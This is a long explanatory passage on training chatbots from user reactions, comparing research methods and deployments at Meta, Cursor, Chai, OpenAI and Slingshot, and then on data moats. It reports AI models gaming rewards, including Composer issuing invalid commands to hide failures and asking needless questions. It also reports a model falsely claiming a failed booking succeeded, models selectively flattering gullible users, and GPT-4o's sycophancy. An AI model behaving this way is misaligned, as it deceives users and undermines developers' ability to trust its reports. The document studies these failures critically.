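Wang and colleagues designed DRIFT to learn from complaints without needing much praise. It starts with responses in WildChat that users were dissatisfied with. The model being trained reads the whole conversation, including the complaint, along with an instruction to improve, and writes a new response to the same request. DPO then trains the model to prefer the new response to the original. The improved model writes the new responses for the next round.

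Before this, the researchers gave the model a "warm start" by training it on 491 cases in which a user was dissatisfied with a response and then satisfied with a revision. They tested the model on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and on AlpacaEval 2, where a separate language model compares the tested model's answers with another model's. The table shows results for the smaller of two models, which has 7 billion parameters.

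| Stage | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 wins | AlpacaEval 2 wins, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| After the warm start | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

The paper reports a rise from 37.7% to 46.6%, but the gain shrinks to three points after correcting for AI judges' tendency to favour long answers. Most of those three points came from the 491 warm-start pairs. On WildBench, however, DRIFT itself contributed most of the improvement.

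DRIFT did better than a similar method in which the model wrote both the preferred and the rejected response. With all the data, that method lowered the WildBench score to 46.2 after two rounds. This suggests that responses real users disliked make better negative examples than ones the model generates. However, the disliked responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, so the model may partly have learned to avoid their style.

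Liu and colleagues, whose mixed results came up earlier, separated the value of a user's complaint from the value of a better answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to three sets of WildChat requests, then trained two weaker models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those responses. MT-Bench is a test of 80 short, two-part questions.

| Requests used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
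|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Drew a complaint, which GPT-4o-mini didn't see | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Drew a complaint, which GPT-4o-mini saw | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved performance on the short questions but made it much worse on the harder ones. On WildBench, even choosing requests that had drawn complaints was no better than choosing at random.

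One possible reason is that the model is trained on the request and the improved response but not the complaint. If one person wanted two sentences and didn't say so until later, the model learns to give two sentences to everyone who makes that kind of request. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to guess what users want but haven't said makes a model worse at following clear instructions, which WildBench requests usually contain.

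DRIFT's better WildBench results don't contradict this, because DRIFT started from a stronger model and used the complaint to train it on what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

The benefit of user feedback in *WildFeedback* also depends on the comparison. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write responses that took users' complaints into account. Training on these responses raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9%. The same training on preferences entirely from GPT-4o raised it to 32.5%, so the users' comments added about two points. For another model, Qwen 2, the data from users did slightly worse, scoring 39.4% against 40.6% for the GPT-4o preferences.

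A more recent method avoids having to decide what is a complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model is to write each word of its response with and without knowing the user's next message:

signal for a word = log(probability given the next message / probability without it)

Suppose the model gives the first word of the third paragraph in the email declining a wedding invitation a probability of 0.4. With the user's reply, "no, I meant something short", in its context, the probability falls to 0.1. The signal is log(0.1 / 0.4), or about −1.4, so training makes the word less likely. If the user had instead asked about train times, the probability would hardly have changed and the signal would be close to zero. The method therefore doesn't need a separate label for whether a follow-up shows interest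 or failure, as long as the model interprets the message correctly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on five measures, including knowledge and creative writing. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding. The gains were modest, but the training needed no annotators, no reward model and no stronger model to write better answers.

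### When no reaction isn't a negative

Copying a response is a fairly good sign that the user liked it, but not copying it is only weak evidence that they disliked it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky made the same assumption about programmes that a household hadn't watched. For chatbots, the strength of this evidence depends on the kind of response. Someone who asks for a paragraph of an essay will probably copy a good one, while hardly anyone copies a friendly reply about their day.

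Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, offer a method called ImplicitRM that estimates both things at once. It assumes that

copied = liked × inclined to copy

where each term is 1 or 0. A copied response must therefore be one the user liked. An uncopied response belongs to one of three groups: liked by someone not inclined to copy, disliked by someone inclined to copy, or disliked by someone who wouldn't have copied it anyway.

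One part of the model estimates y, the chance that the user liked the response, and another estimates t, the chance that the user was inclined to copy. The chance that an uncopied response was liked is then

y × (1 − t) / (1 − y × t)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 60% probability that the user liked a factual answer, where t is 80%, and the same probability that the user liked a friendly reply, where t is 5%.

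| Uncopied response | Calculation | Chance that the user liked it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 0.6 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.48) | 23% |
| Friendly reply | 0.6 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.03) | 59% |

Not being copied is strong evidence against the factual answer but almost no evidence against the friendly reply. In training, the factual answer counts as 23% of a positive example and 77% of a negative one. The model then updates y and t, recalculates these shares and repeats.

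Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the same result on average as training on users' true preferences, provided that the estimated shares are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the developer observes only how often users copy, which depends on y × t. If users copy 3% of friendly replies, they may like 60% of them and copy 5% of those they like, or like 6% and copy 50% of those. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so the developer needs evidence other than copying to distinguish them.

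Search engines solve the equivalent problem of position bias by swapping results at random. A chatbot developer could survey a random sample of users, as Meta does for short videos, and use their answers to estimate y directly.

ImplicitRM's published tests don't settle whether it would work with real users. The researchers took three datasets of explicit judgements and simulated which responses users would have copied. This let them check the model's estimates against the true preferences, and they report that the two matched well. But the simulation assumed that people copy only what they like. Real users also copy bad responses, for instance to paste them into another chatbot and ask what is wrong.

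### Mouse and eye movements

Reading a response produces behavioural data even when the user does nothing else. Chang and colleagues recorded this data from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After they removed people with poor recordings or careless answers, 59 workers and 1,336 questions remained.

Each worker picked a Wikipedia topic, asked at least three questions about it, and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. For 695 of the questions, workers saw two responses side by side, from different models, and said which they preferred. For the others, they saw one response and rated it. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

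The researchers summarised each recording as features such as how far the worker got into each response and how long they spent on it. Workers tended to spend more time on responses they preferred and were more likely to finish them. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the worker's choice from these features and the lengths of the question and responses.

The researchers also used each set of predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' responses from 1 to 10, and the last column shows how much the scores rose.

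| Basis for predicting the choice | Correct predictions | Gain in response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and responses | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Lengths and gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Lengths and mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Lengths, gaze and mouse (best 50 features) | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Lengths, gaze and mouse (all features) | 60.7% | Not reported |
| The worker's actual choice | n/a | 0.11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the text and no training on the data, was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The responses came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors, so the choice often depended on the worker's taste. That makes the task a good test of whether behaviour adds information beyond the text, and it evidently does.

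**The increase from 55% to 64% is probably too large.** A fair test uses data that played no part in any decision about how to build the model. Chang and colleagues used cross-validation, which is normally sound, predicting each fifth of the comparisons with a model trained on the other four-fifths. But they had already used all the comparisons, including those in the test data, to pick the 50 most useful features. They may have picked some features because those happened to fit these particular workers' choices.

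Using all the features avoids this problem and gives 61% accuracy. Some of the difference may be real, since removing irrelevant features often helps, but about 5 points is a safer estimate of the improvement than 9. With only 695 comparisons, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by almost 2 points.

The same workers could also appear in both the training and test data, and 27 people did 80% of the original tasks. A model that has learned how these people read may do worse on other people.

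**The most accurate predictor didn't produce the best chatbot.** Adding gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions slightly but cut the gain in quality from 0.35 to 0.19. Chang and colleagues suggest that the training picked up noise in the gaze data. The main figure of 0.35 is therefore the best result from several versions.

The check with human judges was small and didn't include the best version. For 30 questions, workers compared responses from one of the eight language models. They preferred the version trained with both gaze and mouse data to the one without feedback training, but two workers judging the same responses often disagreed.

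**Mouse movements didn't necessarily beat explicit feedback.** Training on the workers' actual choices improved quality by only 0.11, which is surprising because the random forest's predictions of those same choices were wrong more than a third of the time. This is probably because the researchers used different training methods. The random forest gives a confidence for each prediction, so they could use a variant of DPO that gives confident predictions more weight. The workers hadn't said how confident they were, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for their choices. A fair comparison would use the same method for both, for instance by asking workers how strongly they preferred one response.

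Some features also included behaviour recorded while workers were answering the preference question, so they may partly reflect the act of rating. The random forest had to be trained on explicit choices to link movements to preferences, so this kind of implicit feedback reduces the need for ratings but does not remove it.

**The layout made mouse data unusually informative.** Each response appeared in large type in its own box, and workers had to move the mouse into the box to scroll through long responses. Mouse and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long responses but only weakly for short ones. The gain in quality from mouse data was also largest for long responses.

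An ordinary chatbot has one column of text, so scrolling shows how far someone has read but not which of two responses they went back to. On phones there are no mouse movements to record, although an app could record when people scroll.

The results were much weaker for questions with a single response, which are closer to normal use. Mouse and gaze features explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings from 1 to 5. Workers rarely changed their rating during a conversation, which left little to predict. The random forest correctly predicted whether each response was better than the previous one 63% of the time, but this result was based on only 248 cases and the same selection of features.

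The random forest also can't score a response until a user has read it. An ordinary reward model needs only the text, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would require showing responses to users in every round of training.

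## What happened when live products were trained on user reactions

Chat logs can show which responses users liked, but not how a model will change when a developer rewards it for getting more of those reactions. It may write better responses, but it may also learn reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Several companies have trained products on users' reactions and tested the results on live users, and the published accounts describe both outcomes.

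### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they correlated with users returning. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for differences such as how many prompts each had sent. Users whose share of responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

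These effects are small. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds means 31.6% do, and few users leave hearts on close to a tenth of responses. People who already like the chatbot may also be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, so getting more hearts from someone wouldn't necessarily make them stay.

On new conversations, the reward model trained on hearts scored a response with a heart higher than one without a heart about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

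Meta also checked the reward model's scores against live results. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in an A/B test. This makes the reward model an easy way to screen new versions. But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten directly to get hearts, and the correlation could weaken once a chatbot is trained to produce responses that score well.

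Meta then trained three versions on a mixture of rewards, varying only the weight on hearts. Two reward models based on annotators' judgements scored helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3).

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts in the A/B test | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | n/a | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
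| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The intervals assume that every prompt is independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The 9.7% gain could be luck, but the 28% gain is too large to be explained that way.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time, and a drop of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

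The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users give many of their hearts at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, but not that a farewell has to come at the end of a good conversation. One response greeted a user by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

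Farewells explain little of the increase in hearts, though. If they attract twice as many hearts as other messages, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues don't report whether more users came back, which was the reason for choosing hearts.

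Users rarely leave hearts on refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model sometimes penalised them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward instead. To prevent needless farewells, Meta mainly kept the weight on hearts low. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they didn't test this.

A side experiment is more encouraging for developers who have only ratings of single responses. The researchers took a public set of preference comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better response than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from annotators, so they didn't have the selection bias of users' ratings.

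### Accepted and rejected code

Code completion produces a clearer user reaction than conversation. The code editor Cursor predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it, and the developer presses Tab to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains on these decisions. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect data on it within two hours.

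In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, then

expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept 32% of them, which is again about 25. Rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. Developers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the model wrote better code.

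Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of approval. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for an open-source editor. The system records a rejection if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. It therefore records a rejection when a developer spends 11 seconds checking a suggestion, and it counts a developer as satisfied even if they rewrite the suggestion after accepting it.

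Cursor uses longer-lasting evidence to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a retrained version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the improvement in users' reactions. The account gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

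Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores:

- **Broken commands.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, so that the failure didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.
- **Needless questions.** Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making a risky edit, because it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

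Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because they are trying to get something done, and that each hack then works like a bug report. This is plausible when the hack leaves a developer with unfinished code, but less so when it pleases the user. Replacing users with automatic tests doesn't remove the problem. Cursor also found reward hacking when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

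### Companion chatbots

Companion chat produces no code for users to keep or delete, and companies have mostly measured success by how much people talk and whether they return. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large experiment on Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters. The researchers trained reward models to predict different user reactions. The chatbot then generated several responses to each message and sent the highest-scoring one. The table shows changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

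| Reaction the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether users would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. People may keep talking to a chatbot because it hasn't yet given them what they wanted.

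Explicit ratings were less useful. Chai asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four stars barely changed conversation length (+1.2%, within the margin of error), while one trained to predict at least three stars increased it by 9.8%. Avoiding bad responses apparently mattered more than seeking top ratings. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

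In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues looked at how the responses themselves changed. They used conversations with BlenderBot, an early public chatbot from Meta, to train models that chose the best of 20 candidate responses.

| Basis for choosing the response | Controversial | Unfriendly | Lead over the original in human comparisons |
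|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 17% | 9% | n/a |
| User is likely to reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| User is likely to write at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| User is likely to reply joyfully, in at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is a good way to get one more reply. The percentages look as if they come from about 200 responses per version, so chance could explain some of the rise in controversial messages, though the drop to 8.5% is more convincing. Human judges liked the responses chosen to get long replies best, even though more of them were unfriendly, so a preference comparison wouldn't have exposed that problem. The researchers didn't release any of these versions to users.

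Both studies used models that are now very old. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper on Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, gives user reactions a smaller role. Meta trained mainly on paid annotators' preferences because users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. It used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up only to help select example responses.

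In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

The exception, version 12, shows how training can go too far even when the reward comes mainly from annotators. The reward model scored version 12's responses above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now aims for about 60% on this measure, treats anything over 65% as a warning, and checks whether the results differ between the two sets of prompts. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. This is weak evidence for the exact threshold, but a developer can run the check before release with little effort.

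### Combining signals in a mental health chatbot

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a response, such as agreeing, complaining, describing an insight or returning the next day (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*). The company first tested different combinations of these predictions on simulated users.

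Rewarding only agreement raised predicted retention by 1.47 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.54 points from the combination of rewards the researchers eventually chose. But users wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers think was because they were revealing less, not because they felt better. Rewarding only long messages had the opposite effect, with users dwelling on their problems and expressing more distress. Rewarding retention directly raised predicted retention only about half as much as the combination, because a single response has little effect on whether someone returns.

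The final combination used 26 signals with weights set by hand. Slingshot judged the single-signal versions too risky to try on real users. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users per version, the combination raised the share who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.6. Users also described more insights, reported acting on them more often, and agreed with the chatbot more. The increased agreement could reflect better advice or more flattery. Slingshot didn't measure whether users' depression improved.

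### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

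In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. It doesn't estimate how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

The update passed OpenAI's usual checks. It did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small A/B test liked it, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

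According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that this version was too flattering. If this is right, ratings and return visits both favoured the bad update.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs up, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, which complicates OpenAI's proposed remedy.

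The problem began before the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

### Learning whom to flatter

A model that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to flatter selectively. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users were gullible and rewarded encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible,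 the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of ordinary users approve of a warning and 20% approve of encouragement, and that the figures are reversed for gullible users.

| Behaviour | Calculation | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourage everyone | 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% | 21.2% |
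| Encourage only gullible users | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 80% | 80% |

Training on approval favours the last behaviour, and an A/B test would count it as a small improvement.

In another setting, a booking system failed but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. The models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were often normal, particularly when only 2% of users were gullible.

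The simulated users were cruder than real people, and the researchers deliberately made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in real products. But they show that a developer can't rule it out by looking at averages.

### Which failures users can detect

| Signal | Where | What the model learned | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts (explicit) | Meta AI | Needless farewells | Reading responses and counting "bye" |
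| Thumbs (explicit) | ChatGPT | Flattery | Expert testers, then public use |
| Edits (implicit) | Composer | Avoiding risky edits | Monitoring the rate of edits |
| Replies (implicit) | BlenderBot data | Provoking users | Labelling responses for controversy |
| Agreement (verbal) | Ash, in simulation | Getting users to agree and reveal less | Tracking several behaviours at once |

Explicit ratings are no safer than implicit feedback in these cases, because asking people to judge a response doesn't help if they like being flattered. It matters more whether users can tell that a response has failed. A developer soon notices that Composer hasn't written any code, but a customer may not know that a booking failed.

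In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the day's apparent successes. In a simulated customer service task, customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. A second model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it chose for training were failed requests where the customer had thanked the agent.

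When simulated shoppers did know the outcome, the results depended on how the second model handled politeness. One version mistook polite resignation for success, and three of the five models it trained collapsed. Another ignored unclear reactions, and for two weeks four of its five models did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, however, they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work, because correct examples had become too scarce to sustain the improvement.

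### A/B tests as a safeguard

Companies usually rely on A/B tests to catch bad updates before releasing them to everyone. These tests fail when users like the fault, as happened with GPT-4o. Another weakness is that users change what they ask in response to the model (*When Both Sides Adapt*, 2026).

Suppose a coding assistant satisfies users on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and half of their tasks are hard. Overall satisfaction is 70%. If a new version discourages people from trying hard tasks, and these fall to 20% of the total, satisfaction rises to 82% even though the assistant is no better at either kind of task. Composer's needless questions could have had a similar effect if they had led users to bring it only simple tasks.

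A short test can also understate the benefit of a new ability, because users have learned not to ask for things the chatbot couldn't do. A developer can reduce both errors by also comparing the versions on a fixed set of prompts, but this leaves out whatever users would have learned to ask.

OpenAI responded by promising to let people's concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for flattery, and to try some updates on volunteers first. It made these promises a week after the failed release, before it could know how well they would work.

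## Whether usage data gives chatbot makers a lasting advantage

ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Whether this protects OpenAI from competitors depends on what users' conversations improve. They might improve the general model, a product for a particular task such as coding, or the service to a person the chatbot already knows. All three are called "moats", but they protect a company in different ways. A better general model attracts new users, for example, while a chatbot's memory of one user gives nobody else a reason to choose it.

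### Better general models

Some economists assume that chatbots have the same data feedback loop as search engines. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* assumes, without measuring it, that OpenAI's language models and Google's search engine both improve as they gather data from more users. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that the advantage comes from continuously generating data and combining it across markets. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta draw on user data, licensed text, web pages and data generated by their own models, so a rival that bought one similar dataset would still lack the rest.

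Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, explains that Google's feedback loop is strong because people's use of its search engine clearly shows what they want, and the learning is fully automated. Loops are weak when a company has to ask users for feedback or pay people to interpret it. Chatbots seem to fall in between, because users' comments are common but hard to interpret automatically.

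In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that language models have any such effect so far. In early 2026 he counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equal models that overtook one another every few weeks. If usage data greatly improved general models, ChatGPT's huge audience should have given OpenAI a clear lead. Yet Anthropic's Claude models often topped the benchmarks, although Evans thought hardly any consumers had heard of them. Claude models are still among the strongest in December 2026.

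Anthropic also built a leading model with less access to its users' chats, so a company evidently doesn't need the most usage data to do this. Until October 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). It then changed its terms to get more of this data, which suggests that it expected the data to be useful.

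This comparison is limited because benchmarks may miss improvements in tone or helpfulness that users care about, and because the companies also differ in their researchers and computing power. OpenAI might have fallen behind without its users' data.

Evans also questions how much OpenAI can learn from people who use ChatGPT lightly, since 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. For a general model, though, the total number of messages matters more than the number per person. With 900 million users, if that 80% averaged 200 messages each, they would have sent 144 billion. If 8% of those messages expressed an opinion of the previous response, as at Google, OpenAI would have about 11.5 billion such messages, an average of only 16 per person.

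But many of those comments would teach the model the same thing. The ten-millionth complaint about a long email adds little to the first million, and a competitor with a tenth of the users would also get plenty of these complaints. As in search, having more users should help most with rare requests. It helps less if a complaint reflects a taste that other users don't share.

Competitors that lack usage data can get training data in other ways. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) lists licensed text, synthetic data (written by models), freely available models that others can adapt, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that because data markets are thriving, access to data is not currently a barrier to entry. It calls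 competition authorities' concerns "unjustified and overstated" and warns that early intervention could harm innovation.

*WildFeedback* gives this view some support, since it found that preferences from GPT-4o alone worked about as well as preferences based on users' comments. But this approach requires someone to have already built a stronger model. Distillation can help a developer catch up with the leader, but it is less clear how it would help them overtake it.

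The leading chatbot maker could have a lasting advantage even if competitors can buy data. A newcomer may be able to buy enough to build a good chatbot and still be at a disadvantage if the leader has the same purchased data plus data from a billion users.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that there are few empirical studies of data network effects and little evidence for the theory. That is a good reason not to assume these effects are strong in chatbots, but a lack of studies doesn't show that they are weak.

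Evans thinks usage data could become a lasting advantage if models learned continuously from use. At present, a company collects conversations, selects some and trains a new version, which gives competitors time to respond. If each conversation improved the model for the next user, the company with the most users might improve its model too quickly for competitors to catch up.

### Better products for particular tasks

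The case for a lasting advantage is stronger for coding tools and other agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Cursor can see whether a developer accepts a suggestion and whether the code is still there later, and it can retrain its model within hours. A company that only supplies the underlying model doesn't automatically get this data.

Cursor's results show that usage data can improve a product, but they don't show that a competitor couldn't achieve the same improvement, because they compare the product with its own earlier versions. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, so at least three companies can observe developers at work. Cursor also relied heavily on synthetic tasks to train a later model, which suggests that usage data alone wasn't enough.

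Specialist data from inside businesses could be harder to replace. Evans notes that general models haven't seen what happens inside companies' sales and accounting software, or millions of spreadsheets from investment banks. AI companies can sometimes buy such data or pay people to create it, but he says all the large ones can. Hagiu similarly expects data to protect a company mainly when the data is unique and belongs to that company alone, which he considers rare.

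Business contracts limit this advantage further. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on what companies enter into ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. A bank's analysts might correct the financial models ChatGPT builds for them without improving the version of ChatGPT that other banks use.

The bank may still become harder for a competitor to win over. Hagiu gives the example of a customised model that improves as a company's employees use it, with the improvements kept inside that company. This doesn't help the supplier win its next customer, but a competitor would have to start from scratch with the bank.

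### Better service to a known user

ChatGPT can remember a user's job, family and past projects, so the user may have less to explain than with a new chatbot. Hagiu describes this as a switching cost that grows with use, and Evans calls it "stickiness" rather than a network effect.

A user gains from switching if

weekly benefit of the new chatbot × weeks of use > cost of rebuilding the history

Suppose a user who switches chatbots spends 30 minutes explaining everything again, and the new chatbot's better answers save them one minute a week. They come out ahead only after 30 weeks. If leading models overtake one another every few weeks, switching may not seem worth the trouble. If the user could transfer their history in five minutes, they would come out ahead after five weeks.

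Users can already partly transfer their data to another chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, individual users can request a copy of their data. Past chats are ordinary text, so another chatbot could in principle read them and pick out what matters. But users may not know they can do this, and a competitor may not make good use of the export. Employees on ChatGPT Business or Enterprise can't export their own data and have to go through the workspace's owner.

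There is little public evidence on how much a chatbot's memory of its users discourages them from switching to another. At the German news outlet described earlier, extra data about a reader soon made little difference. If chatbots are similar, a new one might catch up in only a few weeks with one that has years of history. Someone who consults a chatbot about a long illness or a novel in progress would probably lose more by switching than someone who asks for recipes.

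Light use also limits this advantage. Sixteen comments a year reveal little about a person's taste, though the person's requests contain personal details. Evans argues that most people don't use chatbots enough to benefit from memory.

Existing platforms may know more about a user than any chatbot company. Google, for example, has many people's emails and calendars. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google and other designated companies to get a user's consent before combining personal data across their main services. Ribera Martínez (2026) argues in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* that such rules were designed for traditional platforms and conflict with how language models work, so they could stifle innovation. The rules also make it harder for Google to use what it knows about a user to give its chatbot an advantage.

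### Advertising brings clicks back

Advertising has given ChatGPT a new supply of clicks. OpenAI places ads below responses on its free tier, but not on its Plus, Pro or Business plans. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system works:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, then looks for matching ads.
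2. A language model reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
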